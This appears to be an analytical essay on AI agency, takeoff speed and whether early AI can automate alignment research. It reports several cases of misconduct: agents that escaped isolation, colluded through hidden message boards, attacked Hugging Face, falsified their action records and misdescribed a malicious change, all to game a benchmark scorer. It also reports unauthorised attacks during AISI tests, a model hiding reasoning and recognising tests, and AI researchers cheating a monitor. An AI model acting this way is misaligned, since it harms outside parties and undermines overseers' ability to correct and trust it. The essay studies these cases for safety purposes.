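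OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the internal model as a prototype that the company did not intend to release.

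The investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the benchmark was scored. Early reports had described the attack as theft, and The Decoder wrote that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. But the investigation found that within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for every task. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. To make their cheating look legitimate, they tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, alter the records of their own actions and learn how the scorer worked.

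As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents could have earned full marks just by submitting the flags, but they spent days trying to satisfy a judge whose existence they had inferred from a research paper.

In making this mistake, the agents acted as though they wanted a good score and had a false belief about how to get one. Their assigned task was to break in through a particular weakness. An agent that cared about that task would have reported that it was impossible, and an agent with a grand plan of its own would have had little reason to worry about the score.

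METR used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
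| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. The researchers relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, though Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

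Two-thirds of the agents sought infrastructure or login details to get a test result. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will seek these kinds of resources.

### Whether the agents cared about each other

Some of the behaviour is harder to explain as a pursuit of high scores. Agents shared discoveries freely, often with no benefit to their own task. Some took risks that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn something. One agent, recruited by others, agreed to end its run early to gather information about the scorer, although it had a very large budget left. Recruiters sometimes put considerable pressure on volunteers.

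Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they had already seen a flag by an illegitimate route and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. Another agent invented a way to collect information from the scorer after submission, but deleted its experiment minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own result too great. This suggests that agents cared about their own scores and did more for the group when they thought those scores were already lost.

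But METR found the agents more generous than that account predicts. It did not notice agents free-riding on others' work, and their written reasoning often mentioned helping "peers" or the "collective". One OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the habit. If so, the agents may have been applying that training in a setting where nobody wanted them to collaborate.

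An agent that values copies of itself wherever it meets them would have something like a stable goal. Agents that ended their own runs early clearly weren't trying above all to keep running, but this doesn't count against a shared goal, since a copy that wants the group to succeed can accept ending its own run. OpenAI's agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since at least May 2026, so the habit recurred, but it could still be a useful trick that agents rediscovered whenever they got stuck.

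The attack also lasted longer than some of the agents that contributed to it. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then coordinated the work of hundreds of others. No agent needed to keep a single goal from beginning to end, because the plans stayed on the board and new agents took them up. Measurements of one model answering one question at a time would miss this kind of coherence.

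### Restraint and concealment

Most agents knew that they were doing something wrong, or at least unauthorised. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to join because it considered the attack malicious. A third asked the group whether to email a real researcher for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did. METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

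The agents put a lot of effort into deceiving the scorer. At least 7% of the transcripts contained small tests in which an agent had falsified the record of an action. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In a representative example of the worst cases, an agent gave a misleading description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

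The agents also made little effort to hide their reasoning, although anyone with the full transcript could read it. This is some evidence against hidden long-term aims, because an agent protecting such an aim should have worried about human readers more than about an automatic scorer. The evidence isn't conclusive, because METR's searches could have missed rare or subtle deception, especially as a model involved in the attack did much of the searching.

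The investigation dealt almost entirely with 7–13 July, though agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that. OpenAI could redact confidential material, and METR could not run new experiments on the main model. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

### The AI Security Institute's runs

Two weeks later, something similar happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In late July it ran 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.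 Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. AISI reports that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm, in a passage of its technical report quoted by Willison (2026).

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the agents were still trying to complete the challenge when they did this, but it also reports signs of possible deception. Out-Law, a legal news service, found five possible contributing factors in the technical report, one of which was that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they mustn't do on the internet. An agent that is told to break into something but given no clear boundary may attack the wrong target just by being persistent. Still, a competent human tester wouldn't need to be told not to attack strangers.

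About 92% of the attempts involved no unauthorised action. A model with a strong, stable goal of reaching the outside world would probably have acted on it more often, unless it rarely found an opportunity.

### Sorting the cases

These incidents can be compared with the three predictions about agents that finish long tasks: that they persist only within the assigned task, that they pursue reward or score in every setting, and that they have accidental goals that stay the same across tasks.

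| Case | Best fit | What else fits | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol's cheating in METR's tests | Pursuit of score | Persistence, if Sol treats passing as the task | Whether Sol cheats as often when it believes nobody will score the attempt |
| Publishing the training result | Persistence | A forgotten instruction | Whether the model publishes when the challenge doesn't ask it to |
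| Seeking other systems' private solutions | Persistence or pursuit of score | | Whether the model still seeks them when the user asks only for a new method |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Pursuit of score | Persistence; perhaps a stable wish to help other agents | Whether the same model seeks out and helps other agents during unrelated, solvable work |
| AISI's runs | Persistence | Pursuit of score | Whether a clear prohibition stops the behaviour |

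Accidental stable goals are not the best explanation for any of these cases. But each took place within a single task, so none can show whether an agent keeps the same goal across tasks. Most were also tests with a score, and an agent that pursues a high score only in that test will act the same as one that pursues high scores in every task until someone gives them a different task.

Persistence and pursuit of score are easier to tell apart, because they lead to different behavior when an honest attempt can't succeed. ExploitGym's impossible tasks created that situation by accident, and many agents faked success. Researchers could create it deliberately by giving one model impossible tasks in programming, biology and bookkeeping, telling it in some cases that nobody will grade the work, and checking whether it admits failure. If it fakes success only when it expects a grade, it is probably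 pursuing the grade. If it fakes success in every case, it may be trying to please the user, or may have learned to produce work that looks finished.

An accidental stable goal would show up as the same unrequested aim across unrelated jobs and different prompts, including jobs where it didn't help with the task or the score. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate what motives lay behind the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced them. A record of what each model sought in many different jobs would be much more informative than another detailed account of a single attack.

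### What weak agency did not prevent

Some of these systems were already doing researchers' work. One disproved a mathematical conjecture and improved a method for training language models. Judging by what they pursued, the systems were probably weakly agentic, with aims that came from the assigned task or its score. This supports the view that useful AI would come before coherent agency. The support would be weaker if the systems turned out to pursue score in the same way on every task, since that would count as a stable goal.

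Weak agency did not prove safe, since hundreds of agents broke into a real company to pass a test. The attack also suggests that a group can meet Carlsmith's condition on execution even when its members change. The persistence that let OpenAI's model finish its research also led it to break out of its sandbox, much as Soares would have expected, although its goal came from the challenge rather than from the model itself.

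People regained control when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, but by then most of the important coordinators had stopped, probably because some outside process ended their runs. METR doesn't know what that process was, or whether the agents would have found what they were looking for if they had continued. The defence therefore depended partly on luck, so the outcome is weak evidence that people could stop a similar attack by more capable agents.

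METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report overt cheating, the company would probably also detect systematic power-seeking. METR said it might worry more if later models seemed to behave much better, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI says it is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But Transformer reports that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models, can leave incriminating information out of its visible reasoning, and is unusually good at recognising tests. It may therefore behave well in tests partly because it recognises them.

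## Takeoff speed and the length of the window

Even if useful AI comes before coherent agents, people may have little time to use it. The window opens at one level of AI capability and closes at a higher one, and takeoff speed determines how long AI takes to get from one to the other. Progress that takes five years at one speed would take six months at ten times that speed.

AI can speed up some alignment work, but other things will take about as long as ever. Training a large model can take months, and governments often need years to agree on a law. People who agree about what AI can do at each stage may therefore disagree about whether anyone will have time to benefit from it.

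### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes a competition between two feedback loops. In one, AI helps with AI research, which produces more capable AI that helps even more. In the other, AI that people can trust helps them make AI development safer, so they can trust more capable AI with more of the safety work. That work includes making AI systems safe, working out how dangerous they are, and restraining development when the danger is too great. Carlsmith hopes the second loop can keep up with the first.

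He calls the best time to do this the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve safety greatly but not to overpower people, given the precautions they have taken. The "spicy zone" comes next, when AI could overpower people if it tried, but people are still using it for safety work. For example, suppose an AI checks a new model's code for hidden backdoors. If the AI turned out to be untrustworthy, people would survive in the sweet spot, but in the spicy zone their survival might depend on the AI not wanting to betray them.

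The sweet spot ends when AI can overpower people, whatever its goals are. The window closes only when coherent agents become too capable to correct, so if coherence comes late, the window could extend into the spicy zone. Better security and monitoring can also lengthen the sweet spot without slowing AI down, because they raise the capability an AI needs to overpower people.

Some alignment researchers deny that safety research has a feedback loop comparable to the one in capabilities research. When AI improves a training method, developers can quickly check test scores to see whether the change worked, and the company can sell the result. But a more capable AI isn't automatically easier to trust, and researchers can't use a score to confirm that a safety method will still work on a future system. Companies also have less commercial reason to fund safety work. If these critics are right,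 safety research falls further behind with each advance in AI and could catch up only if AI development halted.

One reply is that the safety loop can be weaker than the other if the first AI researchers are already well aligned. Suppose a company can run the equivalent of 100,000 researchers, each working ten times as fast as a person. If it assigns a fifth of them to alignment, it gets 200,000 researcher-years of alignment work every year. A small share of the labour might then be enough, unless takeoff is very fast or alignment is very hard. But this reply assumes that the AI does careful, honest work on questions whose answers people can't easily check, and getting it to do so is a large part of the alignment problem.

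### A worked example

METR's time horizons offer a simple way to convert a gap in capability into months. Nobody knows the real thresholds, but suppose AI becomes useful for alignment research when its 50% time horizon reaches 32 hours, and too capable to correct when it reaches 2,048 hours, which is about a year of full-time work. The horizon would have to double six times between the two thresholds (32 × 2⁶ = 2,048).

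AI will speed up only part of alignment research. Suppose 30% of the work can't go any faster, perhaps because researchers are waiting for an experiment to finish, and the rest goes ten times faster. Work that used to take 100 days would then take 30 + 7 = 37 days, so research would run 2.7 times faster overall.

| Time per doubling | Length of window | Alignment work done, in months at human pace |
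|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 41 months | 110 |
| 4 months | 24 months | 65 |
| 89 days | 17.5 months | 47 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% less each time | 18.7 months | 51 |
| 4 months at first, then half as long each time | 7.9 months | 21 |

The first rate is close to METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, and 89 days is its January 2026 estimate for models since 2024. Several later estimates are around four months. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 110 days. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

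If alignment needs 36 months of work at human pace, researchers finish in time in every case except the last. Faster AI would not be enough in that case, because even if AI did its 70% of the work instantly, research would run only 3.3 times faster, and 7.9 months would yield 26 months of work. A twelve-month pause in capabilities during the window would raise the total from 21 months to 54. But if the pause also stopped researchers from using AI, it would add only twelve months of work, and the total of 33 would still fall short of 36.

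In the last case, people have little reason to argue about the level at which AI becomes too capable to correct, because raising it would add almost nothing to the window. The doublings take 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 months, and however many more followed, the total would never exceed eight months. If each doubling instead took four months, raising the level by a factor of eight would add a year.

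### What the example leaves out

Some alignment work has to happen in order. Suppose researchers need to run three four-month experiments, each of which depends on the results of the one before. They need at least a year, so they can't finish in a 7.9-month window, however much AI labour they have.

The two thresholds may also be closer together than the example assumes. If AI needs a horizon of 256 hours before it can do useful alignment research, only three doublings remain before it reaches 2,048 hours. At four months per doubling, the window shrinks from 24 months to 12. Soares would expect the thresholds to be close, because he thinks the persistence that makes AI good at long research projects also makes it hard to correct. But the example uses only capability to decide when the window closes. If systems with a 2,048-hour horizon still had no stable goals, people might be able to keep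 correcting them.

Once the window opens, a company may also take a while to notice that its AI has become useful for alignment, decide which results to trust, and reassign staff and computing power. If this takes three months, it uses up an eighth of a 24-month window but more than a third of a 7.9-month one.

### Whether progress can keep accelerating by itself

The last two rows of the table assume that AI progress accelerates. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI could cause such an acceleration by helping with AI research. People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean anything from slight feedback to full automation, so the economists prefer the term "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress speeds up even if developers add no more human researchers or computing power.

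Their model multiplies three quantities:

1. How much faster algorithms improve when research effort rises.
2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on improving it have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Nobody has a good estimate of the second, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

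For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold increase over 16 points would be only about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

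That 9% is an average, and the economists think the real figure is rising. If the first eight points multiplied researchers' productivity by 1.2 and the next eight multiplied it by 3.3, the total would still be a factor of four, but each of the later points would have added about 16%, enough to cross the threshold. The calculation is therefore better evidence about the past two years than about the coming year.

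Feedback below the threshold can also speed up progress a good deal. At 9% per point, each improvement in algorithms would lead to another about 0.6 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 times the original improvement. So AI could more than double the pace of research without causing a runaway acceleration, and that alone might halve the window.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could stop. AI might run out of good training data, or researchers might lack the computing power to test their ideas. AI might also improve only some of the algorithms that matter. For example, a program that already runs at half the maximum speed its chips allow can be made at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

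They also think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow areas where computers can check the answers, such as programming and mathematics. That would be awkward for alignment, because much of its research is hard to check. AI might cross most of the capability gap during a spurt that did little to help alignment researchers.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration very loose and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

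### Measurements from inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several measures of how much AI helps with their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing code themselves to copying short pieces from chatbots and then to using agents that can write whole files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 won half the time.

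OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison describes a chart from the company that shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

Most of these figures measure how much the companies use AI rather than how much faster their research goes. A researcher could spend $600 a day on AI agents and discover nothing. Engineers might also merge more code because it takes less effort to write, even if much of it isn't important.

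Better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one.

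METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. AI contributed mostly by assisting researchers rather than by working alone. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but Infobae notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and employees finishing their own tasks 12 times faster doesn't make the whole company 12 times faster.

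Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to his summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet on its own make the most important contributions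 to training models, but that development could accelerate further.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. The finding is compatible with the economists' estimate, since the pace of progress can double without the acceleration sustaining itself. It makes the slowest row of the worked example less plausible, but it isn't enough to determine whether each later doubling will take 10% less time than the one before, half as long, or about as long.

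The investigation also shows how slowly people may recognise a change. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI helped it make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said its models had not reached that point. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Anthropic had trained several more models by the time METR published its review in November.

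### Forecasts of a fast takeoff and their critics

METR's findings led several people to expect a faster takeoff, including Christiano, who in 2022 had predicted gradual progress. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano said in November 2026 that AI might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. This may be consistent with his earlier view, since progress can pass through every intermediate stage and still be too fast for people to respond, and he had always allowed that the last stages might take only months.

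Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028. He warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default, and says a plan is bad if it only works when the crucial events happen that year.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to expect superintelligence to take most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects it by 2030 and considers it possible in 2027. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI made very fast progress by persistently applying known techniques. If many useful improvements to AI take only patience to find, AI systems making millions of attempts could find them quickly.

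But AI agents doing AI research may run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it will soon strip them, and a second robot of the same kind won't help much. A better robot can reach higher, so takeoff speed depends heavily on how much higher each new model can reach.

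An experiment by METR gives some support to this idea. The Decoder reports that METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, allowing them to spend up to $10,000. People had already made the process 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and the AI models started from one of the later versions. They found only small improvements. METR estimated that people also needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, most of it spent on ideas that failed. However, OpenAI's long-running internal model improved significantly on earlier results in a similar challenge, so this limit may not last.

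Other critics make a broader argument about diminishing returns. In Naam (2026), *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam takes a sceptical view of self-improving AI. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises his main reasons:

- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Each increase in AI capability should speed up research by less than the one before.
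- Faster progress will require exponentially more money and computing power.
- AI progress has not yet accelerated.

Naam wrote the last of these in September 2026, before METR published its data on unreleased models, and METR's results have since weakened it. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The argument about diminishing returns is stronger. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but find that each unit of it takes more resources than the last, and they think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

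Even if these critics are right, the window may not be long enough. Alignment research can also have diminishing returns, and a slowdown that begins after AI becomes too capable to correct would not help. Recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate AI's effect on research. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This is a reason to take the shorter windows seriously. But many of the new forecasts are less independent than they look, because they rely heavily on METR's findings about one company, and outsiders cannot inspect that company's most important evidence.

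### Slowing AI down to lengthen the window

If takeoff is fast, developers could deliberately slow it down. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for having this option in the tenth essay of his series. He expects AI to help a lot with alignment research, but points out that even if AI does most or all of the work, it still matters how much time it has. He wants a pause to allow alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI. He would prefer a system in which developers have to meet a safety standard before each new stage of development, rather than one long pause after which the race resumes.

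A company can slow down alone if it has a lead over its rivals, but faster progress shortens any lead. A company that is two doublings ahead has eight months to spend on safety if each doubling takes four months, and less than six if each takes 89 days. After that, it falls behind unless it resumes development. Carlsmith therefore thinks governments may have to get involved, and he is more optimistic about laws within one country than about agreements between rivals.

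Carlsmith gives an example in which rival countries might not race to build superintelligence, though people often assume they will race whatever happens. Suppose there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds it first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush as well. If it isn't, rushing would raise the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%, so you would probably rather wait. Both countries might then hold back without being forced to, provided each trusts the other to do the same, though a government that doesn't believe in the danger would still rush.

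Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026 so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. The call can lengthen the window only if companies act on it, and METR, whose investigation was under way at the time, found that Anthropic was still improving its models at about double the earlier pace in October.

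Enforcing an international agreement would be difficult. Governments can monitor computing power fairly easily, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide, but algorithms are harder to monitor. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. The acceleration that makes a pause necessary could also shorten it. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the first project would catch up in about thirteen months.

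A pause would probably slow work on algorithms too, since researchers need computing power for experiments. Carlsmith guesses that a large group of countries could prevent anyone from building the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he doubts that a pause could last for decades.

Even a well-enforced agreement could do harm. To decide whether a new system is safe to build, inspectors might need to see technical secrets, which the United States and China would each worry about showing the other. Countries might solve this by putting all advanced AI development into one project, but whoever controlled that project could become dangerously powerful. Democracies could also lose their lead if they slowed down more than authoritarian states. Carlsmith takes these objections seriously and thinks they could outweigh the benefits of some kinds of restraint.

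Delay has downsides even if everyone cooperates. About 0.75% of people die each year, and safe superintelligence might save many of them. Carlsmith also assumes a 0.1% chance each year of some other catastrophe that ends humanity's future. On these figures, he thinks another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight people give to future generations. He expects this reduction to be fairly easy to achieve at first, because researchers can start with the most promising work that nobody has had time to do.

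A pause might not have to be long. In the fastest case of the worked example, researchers could complete the 36 months of work in about five and a half months if they used AI throughout. But they would have to start the pause while their AI was still safe enough to help, and they would have less than eight months to realise they needed one.

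## Whether weakly agentic systems can do alignment research

The period before AI systems become coherent agents is of little use for alignment, however long it lasts, unless the systems available then can do alignment research well. They may lack the stable goals that keep a human researcher returning to the same problem for years. Their usefulness therefore depends on how much of the research requires such goals and on whether anyone can tell good work from bad.

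### Leike's proposal

In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that people could succeed with a less ambitious goal than solving alignment once and for all, by building a system that helps them find better alignment techniques. One commenter said this requires developers to be able to build models that can do alignment research without being dangerous themselves. Developers must also build these models before anyone builds a dangerous one, and early enough for the research to pay off.

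Christiano thought such systems might eventually make his own work irrelevant. But he gave four reasons for people to keep doing alignment research in advance:

- AI might be better at causing trouble than at alignment, or bad at some parts of alignment that people would then have to do.
- People who are good at alignment are more likely to recognise progress, so they can train AI researchers better.
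- Some work has to happen in order, and early work may make it possible to use much more labour later.
- Alignment might be impossible, and the earlier people find out, the better they can respond, for example by avoiding dangerous kinds of AI.

He considered getting good research out of early AI systems about as important as doing the research directly.

### Why checking is the main difficulty

Carlsmith develops Leike's idea in his essay on automating alignment research. His goal is AI that safely does every cognitive task in the field at least as well as top human experts. Building such an AI can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would qualify, and he thinks it is probably much easier. He also expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of this research, since it would eventually need to align its own successors.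 Somebody will therefore probably have AI that could do the research before people lose control, but getting it to do so safely is difficult.

Carlsmith first considers AI that doesn't deliberately sabotage its work. Developers still need to evaluate its research, both to train AI on it and to notice when their methods aren't working. If they can't, the AI may tell them what they want to hear, cheat, or produce work that nobody knows how to judge.

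People can judge research by examining the work itself or the process that produced it. A reader can check the equations in a string theory textbook, or trust the book because of who wrote it. Researchers often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work. They have less such evidence about an AI, so they may need to examine its work more closely than the same work from a colleague.

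Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people check them:

- In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a score improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text.
- In "normal science", people also have to judge whether an experiment was useful and what it means, but they can test their judgements against new data or use mathematics.
- In "conceptual research", people can only think and argue, as in philosophy and futurism.

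Much alignment research is normal science. For example, researchers can test experimentally whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Other alignment research is conceptual, such as identifying a threat that no existing system poses. Carlsmith is more worried about automating conceptual research, because people have a much weaker record of settling disagreements in philosophy than in physics. A very abstract theory, such as relativity, still counts as normal science if it makes testable predictions.

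He therefore suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to improve how people check the conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them. These experiments would help, but a method that catches planted mistakes may still miss other kinds that the researchers didn't think of.

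### Which tasks need long independent planning

Carlsmith points out that a field can have a long-term aim even if not every contributor shares it. The table applies this point to five tasks in alignment research.

| Task | How people can check it | Whether it needs long independent planning |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | Rerun the code and inspect the data | Rarely; most experiments are separate jobs |
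| Interpreting models (working out what happens inside them) | Change the part in question and see whether behaviour changes as predicted | Rarely; many short analyses can add up |
| Proving theorems | Use a proof checker | Sometimes a long search, but with little contact with the world |
| Choosing directions | Wait and see which ones pay off | It needs a long view, but people can make the final choice |
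| Judging whether a proposal is sound | Mostly by argument | No; a reviewer can finish in one sitting |

The tasks that are hardest to check aren't always the ones that need the most agency. A system with no goals beyond the current conversation could review a safety proposal, but people would struggle to tell whether the review was good. Running fifty experiments might take an agent days of persistent work, yet people could check the results fairly easily. Weak agency may therefore be less of an obstacle to alignment research than poor evaluation.

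The tasks are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that tasks that seem clear-cut involve many judgement calls. An AI that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the results. Similarly, a computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem describes real AI systems.

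### Ten failures with a score

The best evidence that AI can do some of this work comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave AI researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten common failures to reduce, including deception, power-seeking and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, the process went as follows:

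1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five AI researchers worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The AI researcher used the method to train a small model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the result went to a forum that all five could read.

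The cycle then repeated, for up to 48 hours. A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, a method that raised a model from 60% to 70% on a benchmark closed a quarter of the gap. The program combined scores across benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on one benchmark and none on another scored zero overall.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

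For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. A single trial run might have shown people how to fix that. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison between AI and people.

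The experiment also shows that this work requires little persistence. Each cycle started in a fresh session, and the AI researcher relied on a file of notes about what it had already tried. It didn't have to keep a goal in mind for two days, because the system around it restated the goal every time. Removing the shared forum lowered the score for sycophancy from 23.3% to 17.1%, though this was a single run. As in the attack on Hugging Face, a shared record provided some of the continuity that might otherwise have come from a single agent with a lasting goal.

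Some of the AI researchers cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an AI researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. Others tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues reported none of these methods as winners. However, the monitor may share some of the researchers' blind spots, because Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases of cheating by Opus 4.8.

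In a smaller study, Chen and colleagues came closer to bootstrapping. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covers only the ten chosen failures, so it doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

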